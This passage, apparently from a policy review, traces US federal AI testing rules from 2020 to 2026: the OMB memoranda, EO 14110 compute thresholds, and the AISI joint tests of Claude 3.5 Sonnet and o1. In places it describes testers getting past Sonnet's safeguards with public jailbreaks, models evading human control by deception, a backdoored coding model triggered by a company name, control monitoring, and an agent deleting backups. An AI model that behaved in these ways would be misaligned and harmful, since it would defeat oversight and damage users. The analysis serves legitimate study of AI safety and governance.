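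NIST has also begun to add detail on how to respond when something goes wrong, which the framework covers only briefly under "manage". More than 400 people attended a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. The resulting report, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), covers attacks on AI systems as well as harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". Its proposed next steps include updating NIST's guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and working out who is responsible when different parties develop, deploy and use a model.

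## Rules for agencies' own use of AI, 2020 to 2026

NIST's framework lets each organisation choose its own tests and limits, but federal agencies have less freedom over the AI they use. Since December 2020, a presidential order and a series of OMB memoranda have directed them to test it and to stop using some systems that fall short. These requirements have continued through two changes of president, although the April 2025 version covers fewer kinds of harm. They don't apply to national security systems. They also give the public no right to sue, so enforcement depends on OMB and each agency's own officials.

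### The order of December 2020

Trump signed Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2020), on 3 December 2020. It sets nine principles for civilian agencies. An agency must use an AI system in ways consistent with the uses its developers trained it for, and must regularly test the system against the principles. The agency should also have a way to switch off a system whose "performance or outcomes" don't fit the intended use. Because this rule includes outcomes, it can cover unintended effects as well as unintended behaviour.

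The order mainly required each agency to publish a yearly inventory of its AI uses and to draw up plans to fix or retire any that broke the order's principles. Agencies only had to "strive" to carry out these plans, within their existing resources. The order did not specify test methods or a passing standard. Later that month, the AI in Government Act became law and required OMB to write more detailed guidance, which took more than three years.

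In the meantime, compliance was poor. Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University searched for public evidence that the government had carried out this order, the AI order of 2019 and the act. In *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, published in December 2022, they reported that they could verify implementation of fewer than 40% of the requirements. Agencies may have met some of the others without announcing it, but the inventories were meant to be public, and roughly half of the agencies had not filed one.

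A year later, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it examined. It also recommended that OMB issue the guidance the law required. OMB accepted one of GAO's recommendations and rejected another, saying it had recently acted, but GAO stood by both.

### The memoranda of 2024 and 2025

On 28 March 2024 OMB issued the guidance as *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as memorandum M-24-10. Biden's executive order on AI had also called for it. Friedler (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, calls such documents "intermediate instruments" because they turn broad principles into procedures that officials can follow. M-24-10 encouraged agencies to draw on NIST's framework but required them to follow a set of minimum practices.

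On 3 April 2025 the Trump administration replaced it with M-25-21, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The 2020 act still required guidance, so the administration could not abolish the old guidance without replacing it.

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI, with extra duties for rights-impacting AI | "High-impact" AI, with a single list of duties |
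| Testing before use | In conditions as close as possible to real use; without good enough results, the agency should not use the AI | Tests and a plan for reducing risk, both reflecting expected real-world outcomes |
| Impact assessment | Purpose, data quality, risks and possible failures, with special attention to underserved communities | Purpose, data quality, costs, and effects on privacy and civil rights; a named official signs to accept the risk |
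| Independent review | An office that did not develop the system checks that it works and that benefits outweigh risks | Someone in the agency who did not develop the system comments on the assessment |
| Monitoring | Continuous, with human review and fresh real-world tests at least once a year | Testing and periodic human review where feasible, at no fixed interval |
| Human oversight | The agency identifies decisions the AI may not make without extra oversight | Oversight "suitable" for the use |
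| Appeal | For rights-impacting AI: notice of a harmful decision, plus human review and an opt-out where practicable | Human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Waivers | The chief AI officer may waive a practice that would raise overall risk or block critical work; OMB may grant one extension of up to a year | The same grounds for waivers; small, short pilots are exempt |
| Deadline | Comply by 1 December 2024 or stop using the AI | Comply by 3 April 2026 or stop using the AI |

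The new memoranda kept much of the 2024 approach, and Brookings read them as a sign of continuity. Both versions require agencies to test commercial products even when the vendor keeps the code and data secret. An agency can query the product and study the answers, or give the vendor test cases and ask for the results. Both versions also advise agencies to check that the vendor hasn't trained the product on the test data.

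Both versions also briefly address specification gaming. In a footnote to M-24-10, OMB advised agencies to train models on a target that represents the real-world outcome they want. M-25-21 requires impact assessments to use "target variables that anticipate real-world outcomes". The hospital model in the first section was trained to produce short recorded waits, a target that meets neither standard. But an agency could satisfy this wording by choosing a sensible target and never test whether the model met the target in an unintended way.

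The independent reviewer lost some influence in 2025. M-24-10 had required the review as part of the process for releasing a system, to establish that the system worked. Under M-25-21, the reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk, and that official can sign despite any objections. The signature is a useful addition, since M-24-10 did not require any individual to sign the decision.

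### How "high-impact" narrowed the coverage

M-24-10 called AI rights-impacting if its output was a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on a particular person's or organisation's rights, opportunities or access to services. AI was safety-impacting if it could significantly affect the safety of people, the environment, infrastructure or strategic assets. M-25-21 combines most of both definitions into one, for high-impact AI, but leaves out effects on the environment.

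Each memorandum lists uses that officials must presume to be covered. Both lists include medical diagnosis, the identification of criminal suspects, benefit decisions and federal hiring. The 2025 list leaves out several uses from 2024, such as protecting voting systems, detecting emotions, judging students and advising on child custody. Any of these could still meet the general definition, but an official now has to determine that it does.

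The wording of the presumption also changed. In 2024 it applied to AI that would "control or significantly influence" a listed decision, but in 2025 the AI has to be a principal basis for the decision. If a program ranks 400 job applicants and a manager reads only the top 20 applications, the ranking is the only basis for rejecting the other 380 people. An agency might still say that the program merely helps, because the manager makes every hiring decision.

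The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI used to support the evaluation of applicants is probably not high-impact, according to Alder (2026) in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*. That may be right for a tool that checks whether forms are complete, but it is hard to defend for the ranking program. OMB wrote in M-25-21 that a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.

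Before 2025, the Department of Homeland Security had already interpreted "rights-impacting" in a way that limited how many systems M-24-10 covered, which Just Security, an online law and policy journal, criticised. M-25-21 then made it easier to take a listed system out of coverage. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could remove a system, after a documented risk assessment, and had to tell OMB within 30 days. Now another official can remove one by notifying the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB receives the reasoning only if it asks. The chief AI officer can still reverse the decision, and agencies still have to publish a summary.

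### What happened to the tests for discrimination

The largest cut was to the tests for unintended effects. Suppose an agency uses a model to flag possible fraud in benefit claims, and 100,000 honest people apply. The model wrongly flags 2% of the 90,000 applicants under 65 and 6% of the 10,000 who are older. Older applicants are three times as likely to be wrongly flagged, but the overall rate of 2.4% might look acceptable.

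M-24-10 required the agency to compare the model's performance across demographic groups in real conditions and to find out whether the model was using other data as a stand-in for a protected trait such as age. The agency then had to reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. If it couldn't adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the model for decisions, as far as the law allowed. It also had to consult affected communities, monitor for discrimination after launch, and tell people when the model had led to a decision against them. These notices also help with testing, because someone who doesn't know that a model flagged her claim can't report an error by the model.

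M-25-21 does not explicitly require the agency to compare groups. It does require the agency to describe what its data contain about protected classes, discuss possible effects on civil rights, and plan how to reduce harms such as unlawful discrimination. The agency's monitoring should also look for violations of civil rights law. A careful official would compare error rates by age, but one who only wrote a paragraph about civil rights and reported the 2.4% could plausibly claim to have complied.

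M-25-21 also changed the wording on discrimination. M-24-10 listed, among the things that create risk, AI outputs that are discriminatory "or have a discriminatory effect", while M-25-21 refers to outputs that discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic. The older wording fits the fraud model better, because the model could have a discriminatory effect even if age was never one of its inputs. According to GAO, the 2020 act asked OMB to identify best practices for dealing with discriminatory impact, but M-25-21 offers few.

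One argument for a shorter list is that comparing groups requires personal data that agencies may not hold. Another is that discrimination laws apply with or without a memorandum. But those laws are usually enforced after someone complains, whereas M-24-10 required agencies to compare groups before using a model on the public.

### Buying AI, and the order against ideological bias

Agencies buy much of their AI, so their tests depend partly on what vendors disclose. In M-25-22, a purchasing memorandum issued the same day as M-25-21, OMB asks agencies to consider requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds AI features to a product already under contract.

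On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which tells agencies to buy only large language models developed in line with two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it should not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and its developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor that breaks these terms and fails to correct the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

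The order's leading example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in its pictures. Trump blamed this on training that put diversity ahead of accuracy. The developer presumably wanted variety in the people shown, but not historical errors. If so, the behaviour was unintended, and a tester could have found it with a few dozen historical prompts.

The instructions for agencies, M-26-04, came on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) applies to every large language model an agency buys, whatever its purpose, except in national security systems. The agency must ask the vendor for four things:

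- a policy on acceptable use
- a model, system or data card, which often includes some test scores
- guides for users
- a way to report biased answers

None of the four has to include a test for political bias. An agency may ask for more, including the vendor's own bias tests and how the vendor ran them. OMB gives the example of paired prompts on political topics. Such prompts can detect a slant whether or not anyone intended it. For example, a tester might make 200 requests for a speech praising a Democratic policy and 200 matching requests about a Republican one. If the model refused 30 of the first set and 10 of the second, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

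M-26-04 therefore requires the paperwork but not the test that could find an unintended slant. The ban on "intentionally" encoded judgments also fails to cover a slant that a model picks up from its training data without any decision by its developer. The general demand for neutral and truthful answers could still cover that case, but OMB sets no pass mark for it. Hickok (2026) criticised the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for subjecting existing contracts to little scrutiny. Agencies have to change those contracts only where practicable, at the latest before they extend them.

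The bias tests also can't replace the group comparisons that M-25-21 dropped. A chatbot that treats both political parties evenly may still give worse advice to people who write in Vietnamese. M-26-04 mentions benchmarks that compare languages, but only as an option. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### The deadline of April 2026

Agencies had a year to apply M-25-21's minimum practices, and there were early signs that some would be late. They were supposed to publish compliance plans by 30 September 2025, but FedScoop could find only about 20. Some months later, MeriTalk reported that the FBI had not completed the impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses. Immigration and Customs Enforcement was already using Mobile Fortify, an app that identifies people from photographs taken by agents, but according to FedScoop, the agency had not finished assessing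 the app's impact or working out how to monitor it.

FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* gives the most detailed account of what happened next. FedScoop's reporters contacted 28 agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, which include help with reading breast exams, and had withdrawn or retired four others. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every use that did not comply. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete. The State Department's inventory gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses.

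Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither published an update nor replied to the reporters. This doesn't prove that they broke the rules, but nobody outside could check, and they run some of the systems most likely to harm people. Even a complete inventory mostly records whether an agency says it has carried out a practice. The procedures reported in the Veterans Affairs entries are encouraging, but readers still need the error rates to judge whether the tests were any good.

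Few agencies used waivers. FedScoop identified one, at the Energy Department, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, though, so it needed no waiver.

Several agencies instead changed a system's status. The Energy Department reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. These decisions may well be correct, since an office assistant is rarely a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. The change to ICE's licence-plate tracking tool is more troubling. FedScoop found that ICE had moved the tool back to pilot status without explanation and deleted its safeguard entries, all of which had previously read "in-progress". M-25-21 exempts pilots only if they are limited in scale and duration and approved by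 the chief AI officer.

An agency can also report that it has no high-impact uses, as the Small Business Administration did before the deadline. In September the SBA's inspector general told the agency to improve how it classifies such uses, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026).

### Why agencies fell behind

Agencies gave several explanations. The Environmental Protection Agency said it was still confirming the status of its systems across its offices. Homeland Security had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, after a 43-day shutdown the year before. Darrell West of Brookings rejected the shutdown as an excuse because the department had known the date for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that agencies had in effect had two years, because so many of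 the practices came from M-24-10.

Some of the difficulty comes from the guidance itself. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, found that agencies and vendors can struggle to tell when in the buying process they should assess a system's risks. In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) compared guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) with ten privacy challenges identified by an expert panel. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance*, the guidance fully addressed only two of them and did not fully address how agencies should evaluate and audit their systems.

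GAO also interviewed officials at five agencies that buy AI. It listed early testing, continuous evaluation and access to experts among their main difficulties. It found that the agencies were not yet systematically collecting lessons from their purchases, so one office could repeat another's mistake.

Staffing may be the hardest problem to fix with better guidance. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, quotes an IT official at the Agriculture Department, which was trying to "get smarter" about AI with fewer resources. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a week and a person needs three minutes to check each one, the checking takes 500 hours a week, the work of more than 12 full-time employees. An agency could instead check a random sample, which would measure the error rate but leave most mistakes uncorrected. Under M-25-21, an agency that can't provide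 suitable oversight for a high-impact system must get a waiver or switch the system off.

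## 2023 to January 2025: testing the most capable models under Biden

OMB's memoranda apply to a model only when a federal agency wants to use it. In early 2023, no general federal rule required chatbot developers to test their products before release or share any results with the government. The Biden administration tried to change this for frontier models, first through company promises and then through an executive order. It also founded an institute to run its own tests, though companies could decline to take part.

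### What seven companies promised in July 2023

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to voluntary commitments, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to have both their own staff and outside experts red-team each major new model. Testers would look at whether the model could help someone build weapons or attack computers, what it could do when connected to tools or physical systems, whether it could copy itself, and whether it was biased. The companies also promised to publish reports on their safety tests and to reward outsiders who found weaknesses.

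This list touches on unintended behaviour and unintended effects as well as misuse. But the testing promise applied only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, it did not require a company to test a new model that matched GPT-4 but did not surpass it.

Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed out that the commitments do not explain how red-team results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could therefore find a serious flaw, describe it in its report and release the model anyway without violating the commitments. The text also leaves open whether outside experts will test the final version or an earlier one that may still change. An Associated Press story published by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted the lack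 of detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

### Executive Order 14110 and "dual-use" models

Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 made some disclosure compulsory. It created the category of "dual-use foundation model" for general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples of what such a model could do: make it much easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software flaws automatically, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards.

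Only the last example is mainly about unintended behaviour, and few federal documents of the time mentioned the problem at all.

Nobody can tell whether a model fits this definition without testing it, so the order temporarily used computing power instead. Until the Commerce Department set other conditions, developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic), or more than 10^23 if they trained it mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second.

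At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach the main threshold in 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. Real training is slower because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A leading AI chip of 2023 could perform about 10^15 operations a second. If a company ran 20,000 of them at 40% of that speed, they would perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second together and reach the threshold in about 145 days. At $2 an hour per chip, the run would cost about $140 million.

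Under a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per parameter for each word piece in the training text. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore pass 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion word pieces. Outside estimates put the models of October 2023 below the main threshold, so it was aimed at the next generation.

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower. A hundred of the same chips could reach it in about a month, for roughly $140,000.

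### A duty to report tests, but not to run them

Developers above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, their security, who held the model's parameters, and how the model had performed in red-teaming. Until NIST wrote guidance on red-teaming, the reports had to include the results of any tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Deception was not on this interim list, although it was in the definition.

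This part of the order required companies to report test results but not to run tests, although the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, described it as "AI model testing and reporting requirements". A company that had run no tests on these subjects had no results to report. Such a rule could discourage testing, because companies would have to explain any alarming results to the government.

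Commerce sent developers a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). Developers would report every quarter on their current work and their plans for the next six months, then answer follow-up questions within 30 days.

Commerce's proposal gave more weight to unintended behaviour than the order's interim list did. It said that products built on these models might behave unpredictably and cause dangerous accidents, including in defence work where people could die. Commerce therefore wanted to know how developers had tested their models for safety and reliability, as well as what they had learned about weapons and hacking. It had not issued a final rule when Biden left office.

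### The AI Safety Institute's first agreements

The AI Safety Institute, which Commerce set up inside NIST after the order, was responsible for developing tests and guidelines but could not require companies to provide access to their models. On 29 August 2024 it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that provided for access to their major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding.

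### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In autumn 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. They gave the developers initial findings before each release and published reports two to four weeks after it. Far stronger models have since replaced both, so the scores are useful mainly as a record of how the testing worked.

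The institutes tested both models' skills in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and also tested the upgraded Sonnet's safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* compares that model with the previous Sonnet and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* compares o1 with those three models and the upgraded Sonnet.

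In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of its steps so far. The model replied with a command, and the software ran it on an isolated virtual computer and added the result to the next prompt. The American cyber test used 40 public challenges from hacking competitions. In each, the agent had to exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. In the test of o1, the agent had ten tries at each challenge and up to 100 messages per try.

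o1 scored 45%, meaning that it found 18 of the 40 flags at least once in ten tries. Its average success rate on a single try was 35%. The more generous measure makes sense for hacking, because an attacker can try again and can usually tell when an attack has worked. A model with only a 7% chance on each independent try has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
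|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: cyber challenges at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine learning model (100% = best human improvement) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The apprentice-level score for o1 is uncertain because NIST's web summary gives it as 36%, but the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives 46%.

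Small gaps in the table are weak evidence that one model is better than another. Sonnet solved 13 of 40 challenges (32.5%), one fewer than the best comparison model, and the standard error on such a score is about 7 percentage points. o1's lead is somewhat better evidence, because o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three more in cryptography. Changes in method can affect scores as much as the choice of model. None of the four models in the Sonnet test scored above 36% on the British apprentice-level tasks in November, but the best of the same four scored 46% in December, apparently on the same challenges. The testers may have changed the agent or the scoring.

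The American institute tested biology with multiple-choice questions about practical research. Without tools, Sonnet did worse than human experts in every category except reading tables. With tools, it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences, so testing it only without tools would have underestimated its abilities. The British institute did not publish its biology results.

The safeguard tests gave the clearest results. American testers got past Sonnet's built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. British testers could also routinely get past the safeguards. NIST noted that other models had shown the same weakness, and that developers may have further protections outside the model. Anthropic received the initial findings before release, but no federal rule required it to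 fix the problem first.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned readers not to treat the results as evidence that Sonnet was safe or appropriate for release. The institutes had tested it for a limited time, in a few domains, and had spent far less than it would cost to have people do the same tasks. Users with more time would probably get better performance from it and defeat more of its safeguards. The testers had also tuned their agents to suit Sonnet, which may have exaggerated its lead over other models. The version of o1 they received had trouble using tools and lacked some of the protections planned for release, so the public version could have been more capable and better protected.

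The four domains don't include what a model might do against its user's wishes. A good score in AI development shows that a model could help build other models, but not whether it would do so without being asked. OpenAI's own *o1 System Card* (2024) addresses such behavior more directly, covering tests for false statements and bias and describing research on monitoring the model's written reasoning for deception.

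### The national security memorandum of October 2024

On 24 October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum that gave the institute's voluntary tests a formal role in government. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* notes that the memorandum focuses on frontier models, unlike the much broader 2023 order.

The White House text listed "deliberate misuse and accidents" among the sources of risk. It made the institute the government's main contact for AI developers and told it to seek, within 180 days, to test at least two frontier models before release. The tests had to assess whether a model could assist cyberattacks, speed up work on biological or chemical weapons, "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", or automate the development of other models with such abilities. Sonnet had come out two days before the signing, so only the o1 report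 could count toward the two-model target.

Other agencies took on classified tests. The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop rapid tests for cyber threats. The Energy Department had to test models for nuclear risks, both as supplied and, where appropriate, after further training that might make them more dangerous. If the institute or another agency found that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would inform the developer and pass on any recommendations, but the memorandum gave it no power to block a release.

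### AI 800-1: guidance on misuse

The memorandum also required the U.S. AI Safety Institute to publish guidance for developers on testing and managing risk. The institute had released a draft in July 2024, and it released a second, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), in January 2025. The second draft is voluntary and sets seven objectives, from identifying risks before training to disclosing how the company managed them.

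A developer starts by writing threat profiles. Each one identifies who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, which tasks the model could help with, and the harm that would follow. Suppose a gang wants to lock a hospital's files and demand a ransom. It has a 50% chance of finding a weak server, a 10% chance of writing code that breaks into it, and a 50% chance of then spreading through the network unnoticed. If these chances are independent, the gang succeeds 2.5% of the time. A model that raises the chance of writing working code to 40% raises the overall chance of success to 10%, while a model that only raises the chance of finding a server to 60% raises it to 3%. The institute asks developers to estimate this added risk, taking into account the tools that attackers already have.

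Developers can start with cheap automated tests and move to more expensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear. Red teams can't ethically attack a real hospital, for example, so they need substitute tasks. The institute says these should be at least as easy as causing the real harm, because a capable red team that fails at an easier task would probably fail at the real attack too, while failure at a harder task would prove little. The red team should also know at least as much about the model as an attacker could.

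A footnote in AI 800-1 excludes accidental harms to public safety from its scope. An AI agent might, for example, delete the hospital's files because it misunderstood an instruction to free up disk space. AI 800-1 does not cover testing for this, though the damage could be as bad as the gang's attack.

### Why most of the tests were about misuse

| Document or test | Misuse | Unintended behaviour | Unintended effects |
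|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments of July 2023 | Weapons and cyberattacks | Self-replication and the effects of tool use | Bias and discrimination |
| Order 14110, reports on frontier models | Most of the interim list | Evading control is in the definition; self-replication is on the interim list | Not on the interim list |
| Joint tests of 2024 | The main concern | Not tested directly | Not tested |
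| Memorandum of October 2024 | Most of the named tests | Accidents and "system autonomy", with little detail | Privacy, bias and other rights, "as appropriate" |
| AI 800-1, second draft | The entire subject | Excluded | Excluded |

Misuse is easier to test for than unintended behaviour. The tester plays someone with a known goal, such as finding a flag, and checks whether the model helped. Even the institute's January 2025 study of agent hijacking was about attackers who trick an agent into working for them. To test for unintended behaviour, the tester has to work out what the model might do when nobody has asked for anything harmful, then create situations in which it might do it.

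Tests of dangerous skills give some indirect evidence about unintended behaviour. A model that can't break into a server when testers ask it to is unlikely to do so by accident. But if the model succeeds, testers also need to know how often it would use the skill without being asked, which the joint tests did not measure.

### Objections to the order

The computing power used to train a model is a crude guide to its danger. The institute acknowledged in AI 800-1 that it has an "uncertain relationship" to a model's capabilities and misuse risk. Better training methods also reduce the computing power needed for a given ability over time. If that amount halves every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2023 could be matched in 2026 with about 1.25 × 10^25, and the equally capable new model would not be covered.

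The main defence of the threshold is that a developer can estimate the operations in a training run before it starts, when there is no model to test. The order also required Commerce to update the threshold regularly, and developers who crossed it had to file a report but were not banned from continuing. The threshold is therefore a reasonable way to choose which companies to question first, though it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is.

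Other critics objected to the order's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Representative Nancy Mace, a Republican, told a committee hearing that the act's use "appears to be executive overreach and quite frankly illegal", and complained that the new powers had no logical end date. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* also called this use of the act overreach.

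The act does let the president collect information from companies, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department argued that makers of aircraft, satellites and security software already depended on AI. Asking for test results is a much milder use of the act than telling a factory what to produce. But the act is a weaker basis for requiring open-ended quarterly reports from companies that sell mostly to the public. The order ended before any court settled whether the act allowed this.

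The burden on smaller firms was probably slight for general-purpose models. Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI* says Commerce expected its rule to affect only a few "well-resourced technology companies", though failure to comply could bring civil or criminal penalties. A company that spends $140 million on a training run can afford quarterly reporting. The concern about smaller firms is stronger for the biological threshold, which a start-up with a dozen employees could cross. Commerce may have intended to drop that threshold, since Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* mentions only 10^26 in its summary of the proposed rule.

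### What ended in January 2025

When Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, developers no longer had to report their training plans or red-team results under it. Commerce no longer had the instruction on which its unfinished rule was based, and the definition that included evading human control no longer had a legal role. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so a president could still have tried to use it to require the reports again.

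The institute and its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI outlasted the order. The October memorandum stayed in force until Trump replaced it in June 2026, and OMB's M-24-10 until April 2025. AI 800-1, which was written partly to carry out the order, was still a draft. NIST (2025) had opened the second round of comments on 15 January, five days before the revocation, and the public had until 15 March to respond.

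## January 2025 to May 2026: the testing centre's new aims under Trump

The AI Safety Institute remained open after Trump revoked Biden's order, but its purpose was unclear. The new administration defined that purpose through a second order that same week, a statement from the commerce secretary in June 2025, and an AI Action Plan in July.

Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 January 2025. It made "global AI dominance" the goal of federal policy, to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, then suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered the new goal. OMB had 60 days to revise its 2024 memoranda, which led to M-25-21. Three of the president's advisers had 180 days to write an action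 plan.

The order contains nothing about testing, and the word "safe" appears in it only once, in the title of the earlier order that Trump had revoked. The Commerce Department treated the centre that tests AI models as a means to dominance, although under the new policy officials could also have treated it as an obstacle.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the change on 3 June 2025 in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He complained that others had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", and in the next sentence promised to keep AI systems secure to "our national security standards". Carvao (2025) called this language somewhat contradictory.

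The tasks listed below the quotation are clearer. CAISI would sign voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security, and help industry write voluntary standards. It would also compare American AI with adversaries' AI and oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

The tests were to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". All three examples mainly concern misuse, and the word "demonstrable" could exclude many other risks. A tester can show that a model will write code to break into a server by asking it to. It is harder to show that a model would delete a company's backups to finish a task sooner, because someone first has to run tests that look for such behaviour. If CAISI waited for proof of the risk before designing those tests, it might never design them.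 But "such as" allows a broader reading, in which a worrying laboratory result is enough to make a risk "demonstrable".

One of CAISI's tasks, to look for backdoors, does touch on unintended behaviour. A backdoor is a hidden feature that changes what a model does when it meets a certain trigger. For example, a coding model might write secure software but produce insecure code when a prompt mentions an American water company. The water company would not have intended this, even if someone else did. The statement mentions backdoors only in adversaries' systems, although an attacker could also plant one in an American model by tampering with its training data.

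### What the AI Action Plan recommends on testing

*America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) is mostly about building data centres, removing regulations and exporting American technology. Its introduction also calls for the government to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI", and four parts of the plan contain advice relevant to testing.

| Part of the plan | Recommended work | Outcomes it could cover |
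|---|---|---|
| Evaluations ecosystem | NIST guidelines to help agencies run their own evaluations; research on measurement; meetings at least twice a year; testbeds in fields such as farming and health care; a consortium to develop shared metrics | Unintended behaviour and unintended effects, though the text names neither |
| Interpretability, control and robustness | A federal research programme; priority in the next national research plan; a "hackathon" in which academics test AI systems | Mainly unintended behaviour; robustness also concerns attackers |
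| National security risks | Tests of frontier models for help with cyberattacks and weapons; tests of adversaries' models; recruitment of AI researchers; regular updates to the tests | Misuse, and hidden behaviour in foreign models |
| Incident response | AI failures in the government's plans for responding to cybersecurity incidents | Any kind, after the failure has happened |

The second part deals with unintended behaviour most directly. The plan says that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict and the model hard to use in defence or wherever lives are at stake. It recommends that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder, lead a programme with CAISI and the National Science Foundation.

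The programme covers interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal workings to find out why it acts as it does. Control researchers look for ways to keep a system from doing damage even if it has picked up a bad goal, for example by having a second model check each action. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it fail.

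The advice on evaluations could eventually have a wider effect, because the plan suggests that regulators explore using evaluations when they apply existing law. For example, the car safety regulator might accept results on a standard test as evidence about a driving system. The plan sets no date or passing score for this.

The drafters reasoned that the risks in American frontier models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. Testing American models would then also help forecast foreign threats, which gives even an administration hostile to regulation a national security reason to keep testing.

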